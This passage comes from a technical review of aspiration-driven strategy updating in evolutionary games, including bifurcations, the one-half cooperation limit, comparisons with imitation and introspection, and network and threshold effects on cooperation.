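At θ ≈ 0.18 the two levels merge and vanish, and the population moves to one half. This is a **saddle-node bifurcation**. It is like a ball resting in a hollow behind a ridge. As the ground tilts, the hollow becomes shallower and the ridge comes closer, until they flatten into a slope and the ball rolls away. The ball's resting place shifts only gradually before then, so its position gives little warning.

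The level of cooperation the population eventually reaches jumps at the transition, but getting there can be slow. Just past the transition, F is still close to zero where the two levels used to be, so cooperation changes slowly there. At θ = 0.18, a population needs about 50 revisions per agent to go from 10 to 35 percent cooperation, and an observer could mistake this for a steady state.

Reducing the noise does not reverse the jump in a large population. In this example, one half is stable at every θ, so a population that has moved there stays there even when θ returns to 0.1. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, found a similar dependence on history in smooth Q-learning, a continuous-time model of reinforcement learners that keep trying apparently inferior actions. As the exploration rate changes, equilibria can merge and vanish in saddle-node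 bifurcations, and the final exploration rate alone does not determine where the agents end up. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration can multiply or divide the agents' eventual payoffs by any chosen factor, depending on the game.

In a finite population, even the "stable" levels are only metastable. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, studied an imitation process with mutations in a coordination game, where matching the other agent gives the highest payoff. A population that starts near one of the two stable levels quickly settles around it, but the time it needs to spread its visits across both grows exponentially with the number of agents. To cross between them, it has to move against the average flow, which requires many agents to make unlikely switches at about the same time. Population size hardly affects the mixing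 time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because there the flow itself carries the population away from where it started.

In their later network paper, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues saw such crossings in simulations of only 100 agents with an average of four neighbours each. At θ = 0.1 the population kept moving between near-full defection and near-full cooperation, so its average level of cooperation did not match any state it stayed in. On irregular networks with the same average number of neighbours, coexistence replaced the outer levels at θ of about 0.1. With more connections, the transition moved towards the well-mixed value.

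### Why the result does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma

The values σ = τ = −2 require R and P to be above m, and S and T below it. R is then larger than T and P larger than S, so an agent always does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes this a coordination game. A Prisoner's Dilemma cannot have these parameters because its T is above R. In the matching game with payoffs of 1 and −2, the two conventions are equally good, and "cooperation" is just a label for one of them.

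For the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the steady-state condition ρ/(1 − ρ) = p_D/p_C gives a stronger result. Suppose first that the normalising factor is 1. Defectors always earn 0.5 more than cooperators, so

p_D/p_C = (1 + exp(x))/(1 + exp(x + 0.5/θ)),

where x is the cooperator's payoff minus m, divided by θ. As ρ rises, so does x, and the ratio on the right falls. But ρ/(1 − ρ) rises with ρ, so the two can be equal at only one value. There is exactly one steady level for each m and θ, and no second level for it to collide with. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' normalising factors complicate the algebra, but at m = 0 and the noise levels in the lifetime table there is still only one level.

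An abrupt loss of cooperation in this dilemma is therefore the end of a metastable state, not a saddle-node bifurcation. Lowering the noise only postpones the loss, although the delay may be longer than anyone needs. In the coordination game, by contrast, keeping θ safely below 0.18 preserves near-consensus for a time that grows exponentially with the population.

### Does a higher threshold still help?

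In the Prisoner's Dilemma at low noise (θ = 0.02), the calculated long-run share of cooperators rises with m, from about 5.5 percent at m = 0 to 22 percent at m = 0.3, 33 percent at m = 0.5 and 49 percent at m = 0.8. This fits Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' conclusion about higher aspirations.

At θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, they found that cooperation first falls and then rises as m increases. The "normalised" columns below are calculated from their equations, and the "plain" columns from the same equations with the normalising factor set to 1.

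| m | θ = 0.1, normalised | θ = 0.1, plain | θ = 0.5, normalised | θ = 0.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 14% | 1% | 45% | 30% |
| −0.3 | 11% | 3% | 44% | 32% |
| 0 | 16% | 12% | 41% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 44% |

The dip appears only in the normalised columns. When m is far below the payoffs, the normalising factor is large (at m = −0.6, it is 1.6 for cooperators and 2.1 for defectors). Dividing by it shrinks the payoff gap, which acts much like extra noise and pushes the share of cooperators towards one half. In the plain version, p_D/p_C rises with m at any given ρ, so the steady share of cooperators can only rise too. The non-monotonic effect therefore comes from how the model scales dissatisfaction, and a modeller with no reason to use that scaling should not expect it.

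Aguilar-Janita and colleagues report that cooperation in the Stag Hunt (R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0, S = −0.5) peaks at an intermediate threshold, near m = 0.5 when θ = 0.1. The peak is sharp in the flow equation, where only about 40 percent of agents cooperate in the long run at m = 0.2. At m = 0.4, 98 percent do, whatever the starting mix, because cooperators in a mostly cooperative population earn well above the threshold, while defectors earn at most 0.5. At m = 0.7, too few cooperators are satisfied, and cooperation settles at 50 percent.

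At m = 0.5, the outcome depends on the starting mix. A population that starts with 90 percent cooperators rises to about 98 percent and stays there, while one that starts evenly mixed settles at about 53 percent. The normalising factor also affects the outcome. In the plain version without it, an evenly mixed population would stay at one half even at m = 0.4.

The Harmony game also has a favourable range of thresholds, and Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that this range persists under some noise. At m = 0.6, the calculated long-run level of cooperation is above 99.9 percent at θ = 0.1, but falls to 78 percent at θ = 0.5.

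Their Snowdrift game (R = 1, T = 1.5, S = 0.5, P = 0) shows most clearly how much the scaling can matter. They found that at higher noise, cooperation hardly depends on m except near m = 0.75. With θ = 0.1, the normalised equations give about 76 percent cooperation at both m = 0 and m = 0.5, but only 46 percent at m = 0.8. Under the plain rule, the drop near m = 0.75 disappears. Cooperators and defectors both earn 0.75 in an evenly mixed population, so they are equally likely to switch, and 50 percent cooperation is a steady level for every m and every positive θ.

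## Whether the threshold beats imitation, and the one-half limit

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues argue that self-evaluation favours cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where imitation leads to defection. They are right about the comparison, but imitation is a weak baseline. Agents that chose by tossing a coin would also cooperate more than imitators, because they would cooperate half the time. With any noise, the standard aspiration rule cannot exceed that rate.

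### Four ways to choose in the same dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5), defectors are always 0.5 ahead. In a large well-mixed population of imitators, the flow is therefore

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)·tanh(0.25/θ)/t₀,

which is negative at every mix and every noise level. At θ = 0.1, cooperation falls from one half to 1 percent in less than five revisions per agent. If imitators ignore payoffs in one revision out of a hundred and pick a strategy at random, about 0.5 percent of them cooperate in the long run.

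A third rule, introspection dynamics, has each agent compare its payoff with what its other strategy would have earned against the same opponents. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) applies this rule to two players who may have different sets of strategies. One player at a time considers switching strategy and does so with a probability given by the Fermi function of the payoff difference. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, so the long-run share of cooperators is 1/(1 + exp(0.5/θ)).

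The table compares the rules at θ = 0.1, with the normalising factor of the aspiration rule set to 1.

| Rule | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Imitation with 1% random choices | 0.5% |
| Introspection | 0.7% |
| Aspiration, m = 0 | 12% |
| Aspiration, m = 0.5 | 33% |
| Aspiration, m = 1 | 48% |
| Coin toss | 50% |

Aspiration-driven agents have the least information of the three kinds and cooperate the most, because nothing tells them that defecting pays more.

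### Deriving the limit

The limit follows from the steady-state condition for noisy populations, ρ·p_C = (1 − ρ)·p_D, where p_C and p_D are the switching probabilities of cooperators and defectors. If defectors earn more at every ρ, they are closer to satisfaction than cooperators, so p_D is smaller than p_C. The two sides are then equal only if defectors outnumber cooperators, which puts ρ below one half.

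The Fermi function also gives a lower bound on cooperation. In this game the ratio p_D/p_C always lies between exp(−0.5/θ) and 1, so cooperation lies between the introspection level and one half. It is close to the introspection level when the threshold m is far below every payoff, and close to one half when m is far above every payoff. Raising the threshold increases cooperation by making agents so dissatisfied that they switch almost regardless of what they earned.

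The argument does not depend on the exact shape of the switching function, but it does need several assumptions:

- Noise is positive. Without it both sides of the balance can be zero, which is how frozen states with more than half cooperators survive.
- Cooperators and defectors revise equally often, and their chance of switching depends on payoff in the same way.
- An agent that switches takes the other strategy.
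- An agent earns more by defecting, whatever the others do.
- The population is well mixed, so cooperators do not meet more cooperators than defectors do.

In a finite population the number of cooperators keeps fluctuating, so the limit applies to its long-run average. Du and colleagues give the equation for the long-run distribution. If ψ_j is the share of time that a population of N agents spends with j cooperators, then

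ψ_j/ψ_(j−1) = [(N − j + 1)/j] · [p_D(j − 1)/p_C(j)].

The first factor is what coin-tossing agents would produce. The second compares a defector among j − 1 cooperators with a cooperator among j − 1 other cooperators. Both face the same opponents, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma the defector earns more and the factor is below 1. This makes every step towards more cooperation less likely than under coin tossing, so average cooperation stays below one half at any positive noise. Lim and Wittek derived the limit for weak selection and found numerically that it also held under strong selection.

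The weak-selection estimate puts cooperation at about 1/2 − c/(8θ), where c is defectors' payoff advantage and θ is the noise level. With c = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, it gives 37.5 percent cooperation at any threshold. The steady-state equation gives between 30 and 44 percent as the threshold m goes from −0.6 to 1, so the threshold still matters at this noise level.

### Does the limit survive the normalising factor?

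The model of Aguilar-Janita and colleagues needs a separate check, because it divides the payoff gaps of cooperators and defectors by different normalising factors. A defector could therefore earn more than a cooperator and still have the smaller normalised gap.

Three ranges of m cover the Prisoner's Dilemma above:

- If m is at most 0.25, the divisors are 1 − m for cooperators and 1.5 − m for defectors. Both normalised gaps equal 1 at full cooperation. As ρ falls, the cooperators' gap shrinks faster because its divisor is smaller.
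- If m is at least 0.75, the divisors are m + 0.5 and m. Both gaps equal −1 at full defection, and as ρ rises the defectors' gap grows faster.
- In between, the divisors are m + 0.5 and 1.5 − m, and the defectors' gap exceeds the cooperators' by 2 − 1.5ρ/(m + 0.5) − 1.5(1 − ρ)/(1.5 − m). Both divisors are above 0.75, so the subtracted terms add up to less than 2.

Defectors are thus closer to satisfaction at every mixed ρ, and the limit holds for every m in this game, though not in every Prisoner's Dilemma with this scaling. If T is 1.1 and m is 5, the cooperators' normalised gap is higher than the defectors', and cooperation settles at about 50.2 percent at θ = 0.5. The excess comes entirely from the scaling, since the plain rule stays below one half in that game too.

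### The ceiling on imitation

Foster and colleagues set out to show that rules like aspiration can escape a limit that applies to imitation. They call an update rule purely extrinsic if an agent's chance of adopting a strategy depends only on payoffs in the current population, rising with the payoffs of those who use that strategy and falling with the payoffs of the rest. Examples are Fermi imitation and the Moran process, in which a randomly chosen agent takes the strategy of an agent chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Under a purely intrinsic rule, an agent's chance of switching depends only on its own payoffs and falls as its current payoff rises. Aspiration and introspection are intrinsic. Neither kind of rule may favour a strategy because of its label.

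Their theorem covers games in which every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population. If random mutations favour neither strategy, the long-run share of cooperators under the Moran process or Fermi imitation is at most one half. The proof compares the real process with one in which all payoffs are equal, so that the strategies are interchangeable and each averages one half. The real payoffs make every step towards cooperation no more likely and every step towards defection no less likely. If two populations in the equal-payoff process receive the same random draws, the one that starts with more cooperators has at least as many as the other at the next step. The disadvantages to cooperation therefore add up over time instead of reversing, which keeps its average at or below one half.

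The theorem applies even where cooperating is in each agent's own interest. If the multiplier r is raised from 2 to 6 in the four-player public goods game where each agent can contribute 1, two contributors produce a pot of 12 and each agent's share is 3. Contributors net 2 and free-riders net 3. A free-rider that started contributing would raise the pot to 18 and net 3.5, but an imitator sees only that free-riders are ahead of contributors and tends to copy them. Under Fermi imitation, r has no effect because all agents receive the same share of the pot, which cancels out of every comparison.

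An aspiration-driven agent never compares itself with others, so the limit on aspiration depends on whether the agent's own payoff would be higher if it cooperated or defected, with everyone else's action fixed. In pairwise games in a large population, this comparison gives the same result as comparing cooperators' payoffs with defectors'. The results differ in a public goods game played by the whole population when r is larger than the number of agents, N.

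Foster and colleagues tested this with 2 to 8 agents who make unequal contributions. They calculated the exact long-run share of cooperators for 280,000 parameter sets under aspiration and 28,000 under each of the other three rules. They varied r, the size of contributions, the mutation rate and how strongly payoffs affect choices, and for aspiration they also varied the threshold. The percentages are the share of parameter sets in which cooperators made up more than one half in the long run.

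| Rule | r below N | r above N |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi imitation | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 0% | 90% |
| Aspiration | 0% | 90% |

The missing 10 percent above N is the tenth of the grid with β = 0, where payoffs have no effect and cooperation is exactly one half. All the other sets with r above N apparently exceeded one half, although a share of 50.1 percent counts the same as one of 95 percent.

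The result supports aspiration less strongly than the phrase "intrinsic escape" in the paper's title suggests. When r exceeds N, agents no longer get a higher payoff by free-riding, so there is no social dilemma. Where the dilemma exists, cooperation under aspiration did not exceed one half in any parameter set. The sweep does show that imitation can keep agents defecting even when each would get a higher payoff by cooperating, and that aspiration does not have this defect.

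Even above N, cooperation first rises with the threshold m and then falls back towards one half. Aspiration separates the two actions best when m lies between the payoff for defecting and the payoff for cooperating. Below that range defectors are satisfied, and above it no agent is.

This also explains a result for larger populations. In simulations with N = 100 and r = 1.3N, introspection was clearly above one half and aspiration only marginally. If half of all possible contributions were made, each agent's share of the pot would be 130, below the threshold of 140. Nearly every agent would then be dissatisfied and switch, whether or not it had contributed. The shortfall of 10 grows in proportion to N, because Foster and colleagues scaled the threshold with total contributions, while an average agent's gain from contributing stays at 0.6. As the population grew, one agent's action therefore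 had less effect on whether its payoff met the threshold, and aspiration's margin above one half narrowed.

### Group games in which cooperation sometimes pays

Between games where defecting always pays and games where cooperating always pays lie those in which the better action depends on how many others cooperate. Du and colleagues derived a condition for these under weak selection. Suppose agents play in groups of d, and let a_k and b_k be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector with k cooperators among the other d − 1 members. Under aspiration, more than half the agents cooperate on average if

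Σ C(d−1, k)·(a_k − b_k) > 0,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to d − 1 and C(d−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of d − 1. Under imitation the corresponding condition is

Σ (a_k − b_k) > 0.

The weights differ because the two populations are usually in different states. With nearly random switching, an aspiration-driven population is usually close to evenly split between strategies, so evenly divided groups count most. Imitators with rare mutations usually all use the same strategy, and a new strategy has to pass through every mix before it takes over, so each group composition counts equally. The threshold m does not appear in either condition.

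In two-player games, aspiration and imitation favour cooperation under the same condition: R + S must exceed T + P. In larger groups the conditions can differ, and either rule may favour cooperation when the other does not. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a public goods game, everyone starts with an endowment, which cooperators invest in full. If too few members contribute, the group loses everything, including the endowments that defectors kept. The table gives the smallest multiplier r that favours cooperation in groups of ten, calculated from the paper's formulas.

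| Contributors needed | Aspiration | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3 |

If seven contributors are needed, an agent with exactly six others contributing decides whether the group gets anything, so it earns more by cooperating. Aspiration gives groups with six other contributors a weight of 84, and gives groups where all nine others contribute, in which free-riding pays, a weight of 1. Imitation weights them equally. If only two contributors are needed, the agent's choice is decisive when exactly one other contributes. Such groups are uncommon in an evenly mixed population, and aspiration then sets a stricter condition for cooperation than imitation does.

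Aspiration does much worse in the multi-player Snowdrift game. One cooperator is enough to give every member a benefit b, and the cooperators split a cost c. In groups of five, aspiration favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 6.2, while imitation requires only 2.3. In groups of ten, the requirements are about 102 and 2.9. A cooperator in this game makes a difference only if nobody else cooperates, which almost never happens in a large, evenly mixed group. So whether aspiration promotes cooperation better than imitation depends on the game as well as the threshold. Du and colleagues found numerically that their condition still predicted well which strategy was more common under stronger selection.

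### Sending dissatisfied agents to cooperation

Lim and Wittek raised cooperation above one half in a real Prisoner's Dilemma by changing which strategy players switch to, rather than the game. Under their rule, "Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate", a dissatisfied defector switches to cooperation, as under the standard rule, but a dissatisfied cooperator keeps cooperating and a satisfied cooperator switches to defection.

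Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma above at θ = 0.1, the two rules give these long-run shares of cooperators:

| m | Standard rule | Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 99% |

Under the changed rule, cooperation crosses one half at m = 0.5, but near-full cooperation requires fairly low noise and an m above the midpoint between R and T, which is 1.25 here. Lim and Wittek also found that a higher cost of cooperating increases cooperation, the opposite of what happens under the standard rule. A higher cost makes cooperators less satisfied, and under the changed rule a dissatisfied cooperator keeps cooperating.

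The rule escapes the limit because it violates the assumption that both strategies respond to payoff in the same way. Foster and colleagues' definitions would exclude it for the same reason, since it directs agents to a strategy by name. Its high cooperation also depends on agents staying dissatisfied. At m = 1.5, nearly all agents cooperate and earn about 1, and they keep cooperating because that payoff is below their aspiration threshold.

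Lim and Wittek justify the rule as help that agents give, at a loss to themselves, only when they are in need, and point to foraging animals that choose between safe and risky options according to whether they have met a requirement. Foraging supports the idea that need can determine which option an animal takes, but it is less clear why an agent in need should choose the option that lowers its own payoff by 0.5. The rule can also be reversed. Yang and Yang, in *Evolutionary game dynamics of combining two different aspiration-driven update rules*, study agents that cooperate when satisfied and defect when dissatisfied, alongside agents with the standard rule. In a well-mixed population using only the reversed rule, with m = 0.5 and no noise, everyone would end up cooperating if more than two thirds did so at the start, and everyone would defect if fewer than one third did. Anything in between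 would lead to an even split. With the same game and threshold, changing only which action the rule moves agents to can thus produce a minority of cooperators, an even split or full cooperation.

### Populations that mix the two rules

Mixing different versions of the standard aspiration rule changes little. In *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018), Zhou, Wu and colleagues gave agents different switching functions, making some more reluctant to change than others. Under weak selection, the outcome is the average of what each function would produce alone, weighted by how many agents use it. Du and colleagues' condition stays the same. In public goods games, the averaging also held under strong selection.

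Adding imitators to a well-mixed population creates an interaction between the two rules, because imitators can copy the cooperators that aspiration-driven agents keep supplying. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with m = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, where half the agents use each rule, the steady-state equations give 12 percent cooperation among the imitators, who would all defect on their own, and 42 percent among the aspiration-driven agents, up from 40 percent on their own. The aspiration-driven agents cooperate slightly more because they earn less when imitators defect. Overall cooperation is 27 percent, compared with 20 percent if neither group affected the other. At θ = 0.1, where imitators follow payoffs more closely, only about 0.2 percent of them cooperate.

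In Foster and colleagues' calculations for eight agents, adding introspective agents to a Moran population of imitators reduced cooperation when r was below N, where the game is a dilemma. When r was above N, introspective agents could raise cooperation above one half, but more of them were needed as selection among the imitators became stronger.

The benefit that aspiration-driven agents bring to imitators may not extend to structured populations, where agents interact only with neighbours. *Evolutionary game dynamics of combining the imitation and aspiration-driven update rules* reports that greater use of aspiration promotes cooperation in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma but inhibits it in structured populations. Imitators on a lattice can sustain cooperation by forming clusters, but agents that experiment with defection break up those clusters. Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate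 and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, simulated 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each. In many cases, adding some aspiration-driven agents pushed cooperation below the weighted average of the two pure populations. Cooperation recovered when aspiration-driven agents became more numerous, because they return to cooperating once defection has spread and payoffs are low. *Cooperation guided by the coexistence of imitation dynamics and aspiration dynamics* (2017) likewise found the lowest cooperation at a moderate share of aspiration-driven agents.

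Contrary to the usual advice about thresholds, Takesue found that a low one can help mixed populations cooperate. When one update in ten was a random mutation and the threshold was only 0.1 per neighbour, cooperation in mixed populations often exceeded the weighted average by more than ten percentage points. Agents with such low aspirations tolerate poor payoffs and keep cooperating, which gives nearby imitators a stable partner. Agents with high aspirations cooperate about half the time but switch too often to be stable partners.

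## Networks, unequal thresholds and copying a neighbour

In a well-mixed population, all cooperators earn the same payoff, so they become dissatisfied together. On a network, agents play only with their neighbours, so one cooperator can do well while another is surrounded by defectors. Cooperation then changes in several steps as the threshold rises. It can also climb from a low start if all agents revise at the same time. If dissatisfied agents copy a neighbour instead of trying the other strategy, cooperation can spread to nearly everyone, but it can also disappear permanently.

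### Several jumps instead of one

In a 2025 network study, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues kept the shared threshold and switching rule of their well-mixed model, but averaged each agent's payoff over its neighbours only. They simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma with 500 agents, with an average of between three and six neighbours each. The networks were random regular (all agents have the same number of neighbours), Erdős–Rényi (links fall at random) and scale-free (a few agents have very many neighbours). They also used square lattices of 100 agents to check the general theory.

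With the usual payoffs (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.5), an agent with four neighbours can earn only these averages:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a cooperator | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Payoff of a defector | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

Under the strict rule, each number in the table is a threshold at which cooperation can jump up or down. Cooperation drops when m rises past a number in the cooperators' row, because some cooperators become dissatisfied, and rises when m passes a number in the defectors' row, because some defectors do. The jumps in the simulations occurred at the calculated thresholds. With three or six neighbours, some numbers appear in both rows, and cooperation can rise or fall at those thresholds. On Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks, the possible payoffs differ from agent to agent, so cooperation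 changes in many smaller jumps.

Networks make cooperation more fragile at low thresholds. In a well-mixed population, an even mix of cooperators and defectors does not change for any threshold m below 0.25. When each agent has four neighbours, cooperators with no cooperating neighbour defect as soon as m exceeds −0.5. About one cooperator in sixteen has no cooperating neighbour, so cooperation falls from 50 to 47 percent.

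Defectors always earn at least 0, so none switches while m is below 0, and the number of cooperators can only fall. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues write that the population then settles after a single round. With four neighbours, this is true only up to m = −0.125. Above that value, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours, and each one that switches to defection may push another below the threshold. On a large random regular network, cooperation would fall from 50 to 34 percent in the first round and eventually to about 25 percent. The order in which agents revise doesn't affect this result. The remaining cooperators are the largest group of initial cooperators in which everyone has at least two neighbours in the group.

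The study also measures the share of satisfied agents, because satisfaction and cooperation need not rise and fall together. After that cascade, every agent is satisfied, although only a quarter cooperate. When m is above 1.5, no agent is satisfied, yet cooperation averages one half.

Results from the well-mixed model can also fail to hold on networks in other games. In the coordination game with payoffs of 1 for matching and −2 otherwise (m = 0), a well-mixed population that starts close to an even split stays there. On lattices and scale-free networks with an average of four neighbours, most populations instead ended near full cooperation or full defection, depending on which strategy had the initial majority. An agent with four neighbours is satisfied once three of them match it, so local majorities can form and grow.

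In the Stag Hunt (R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0, S = −0.5) with m = 0.6, a well-mixed population of cooperators recovers from a single defection. On a network, an agent with four neighbours, one of whom defects, still earns 0.625 and stays satisfied. With three neighbours it earns only 0.5, which is below m, so it may start to defect before the first defector returns to cooperating. Even so, in one of the simulations where the stability condition did not hold, cooperation fell at first and then spread to everyone.

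### Why simultaneous updating helps

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found notable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when agents had a moderate threshold, followed it with little noise and all revised their strategies at the same time. Cooperation could then reach a high level even if it started at 10 percent. When agents revised one at a time, cooperation first fell as m increased and then rose towards one half.

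The difference follows from the payoff table. Suppose m = 0.2, each agent has four neighbours and a tenth of the agents cooperate. A defector is then satisfied if at least one of its neighbours cooperates, while a cooperator is satisfied only if at least two do.

If agents revise one at a time, a dissatisfied defector switches to cooperation alone. It then earns −0.5, while the defectors around it earn at least 0.375 because they exploit it. They have no reason to switch too, so the new cooperator soon goes back to defecting. Every new cooperator starts out isolated, so clusters of cooperators cannot grow.

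If all agents revise together, whole neighbourhoods of defectors switch to cooperation in the same round. On a large random regular network, cooperation would jump from 10 to about 60 percent in one round. About 94 percent of the new cooperators would have at least two cooperating neighbours and would be satisfied immediately. Simultaneous moves help a pair of agents in the same way, because neither has to cooperate alone first.

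The result therefore requires all agents to update at the same time, as well as a suitable threshold. Simultaneous updating can also make averages misleading. When nobody is satisfied, for instance, a population can alternate between 10 and 90 percent cooperation and still average 50 percent.

On networks, the effect of noise depends on m and the aspiration threshold. In runs with simultaneous updating that started with 10 percent cooperators, Aguilar-Janita and colleagues found that some noise lowered cooperation when m was below −0.5, because isolated cooperators began to defect. Near m = 0, cooperation peaked at an intermediate noise level for some thresholds. At higher thresholds, more noise moved cooperation towards one half. These levels come from runs of 5,000 rounds and are not long-run values. The starting mix affects populations on networks for even longer than it affects well-mixed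 ones.

### Why the network stops mattering at high noise

Theorists had earlier proved that under weak selection, the network does not affect which strategy is more common, first for regular graphs, in which all agents have the same number of neighbours. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) extends the result to irregular and weighted networks, to a large class of switching functions and to agents with personal thresholds. In all these cases the more common strategy is the risk-dominant one, which earns more against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperation is risk-dominant if R + S exceeds T + P, which is never true in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

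When noise is high, every agent switches with a probability close to one half, so on average about half of an agent's neighbours cooperate, however many it has and whatever it does itself. A cooperator then averages about (R + S)/2 and a defector about (T + P)/2, just as in a well-mixed population. The weak-selection formula for such populations, 1/2 − c/(8θ), where c is the defectors' payoff advantage, therefore holds for any number of neighbours. At θ = 0.1, the formula gives a cooperation level of minus 12.5 percent in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, which is impossible, so the approximation fails at that value.

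The weak-selection theorem and the network study are both right because they describe different noise levels. At low noise, an agent's strategy is no longer independent of its neighbours' strategies. A cooperator with cooperating neighbours keeps cooperating, while one without them stops, so the remaining cooperators tend to be next to each other. How often they end up together depends on who is connected to whom.

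The theorem predicts which strategy will be more common, but not the exact level of cooperation once selection is no longer weak. If it predicts more defection than cooperation, for example, networks with 10 and 45 percent cooperation would both fit. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues suggest that modellers may need fairly high noise to reproduce experiments in which the network made little difference.

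### What unequal thresholds change

Personal thresholds do not appear in the weak-selection formula because an agent keeps its threshold when it switches strategy. An agent with a high threshold m leaves both cooperation and defection more readily, and at high noise the two effects cancel. The weighted-average rule that Zhou and colleagues found for agents with different switching functions also holds on regular graphs if selection is weak.

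The cancellation fails under the strict rule. In one example, a large well-mixed population starts evenly split between cooperators and defectors, and half the agents have a threshold of 0.3 while the other half have a threshold of 0.9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators earn 0.25 at first, so those with the low threshold switch to defecting and are then satisfied. Agents with the high threshold are never satisfied and cooperate half the time. Overall cooperation settles at 25 percent. If everyone had the average threshold of 0.6, it would settle at 40 percent.

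Unequal thresholds also create lasting inequality in payoffs. The undemanding agents in this example always defect and earn 0.375 per encounter, while the demanding ones keep trying cooperation and average 0.125. With a common threshold of 0.6, all agents would average 0.4 over time, so the difference in thresholds leaves both groups worse off.

In other cases a spread of thresholds raises cooperation. If a tenth of the agents cooperate at the start and everyone has a threshold of 0.15, cooperation stays at 10 percent. If half the agents instead have a threshold of −0.6 and half have 0.9, the average is still 0.15, but cooperation rises to 30 percent. It stays at 10 percent in the low-threshold half and rises to 50 percent in the other half. The average threshold is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

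Thresholds can also differ because agents compare themselves with different neighbours. *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Amaral, Wardil and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which each agent's threshold is the average payoff of its neighbours. An agent that falls short still switches to the other strategy, without copying anyone. In simulations with P = S = 0, cooperation survived even when the temptation T was high. In the paper's approximation for very large T and no noise, at least a fifth of agents cooperate.

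In this model, a defector with four defecting neighbours earns 0. If those neighbours also border cooperators, they earn more than 0, so the defector in the middle is dissatisfied and tries cooperating. New cooperators thus appear two steps away from existing ones, and cooperation spreads in small chequerboard patterns instead of large clusters. Amaral and colleagues found that the outcome was largely independent of the network, because these patterns are so local that the wider network hardly affects them. The weak-selection theorem also gives network independence, but for a different reason.

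*Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2010) uses "aspiration" differently, for a parameter that influences which neighbour an agent considers copying. Some agents ignore this parameter and choose a neighbour at random. The model therefore cannot show what happens when agents differ in the payoff that satisfies them.

### Copying a neighbour only when dissatisfied

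Under win-stay, lose-learn, a satisfied agent keeps its strategy. A dissatisfied agent picks a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability given by the Fermi function of the difference in their payoffs. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this rule on square lattices of 10,000 to 160,000 agents, each with four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b, with b between 1 and 2. A strict threshold determined whether an agent was satisfied, and noise affected only the payoff comparison.

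With m as the threshold per neighbour, a cooperator is satisfied if at least 4m of its neighbours cooperate. A defector with n cooperating neighbours is satisfied if nb is at least 4m. From a random start with half the agents cooperating, the outcomes were:

| m | Cooperating neighbours that satisfy a cooperator | Cooperation reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | 50%, nobody changes |
| above 0, up to 0.25 | 1 | about 47%, whatever b is |
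| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | 2 | about 70% at m = 0.4 if b is at most 1.6 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 3 | nearly 100% at m = 0.6 if b is at most 1.2 |
| above 0.75, up to 1 | 4 | at m = 0.8, cooperation fails even if b is barely above 1 |

When m reaches 2, no payoff can satisfy anyone, and the rule becomes ordinary imitation. Cooperators then survive only if b is below 1.05. A moderate threshold sustains much more cooperation than copying alone, and more than the one-half limit for plain switching in a well-mixed population with noise.

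The limits on b come from the defectors. At m = 0.4, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns b in total and needs 1.6. If b is below 1.6, the defector is dissatisfied and may copy that neighbour, but if b is higher, it is satisfied and keeps exploiting it. At m = 0.6, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b and needs 2.4, so the limit is b = 1.2. Cooperation and satisfaction both fall when b rises above the limit for the given m.

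Liu and colleagues also placed small groups of cooperators among defectors to see which ones survive:

- A single cooperator earns nothing, so at any m above 0 it copies a defector.
- Two adjacent cooperators earn 0.25 per neighbour. They survive if m is at most 0.25, but they cannot spread, because the defectors around them are satisfied too.
- In a square block of four, each cooperator earns 0.5 per neighbour and each defector at the edge earns b/4. If m is at most b/4, nothing changes. If m is between b/4 and 0.5, the cooperators are satisfied and the defectors are not, so the block grows until cooperators dominate. Above 0.5, defectors wipe it out.
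- In two adjacent rows, each cooperator earns 0.75 per neighbour. The rows can hold their ground up to m = 0.75, but they spread easily only up to 0.5.

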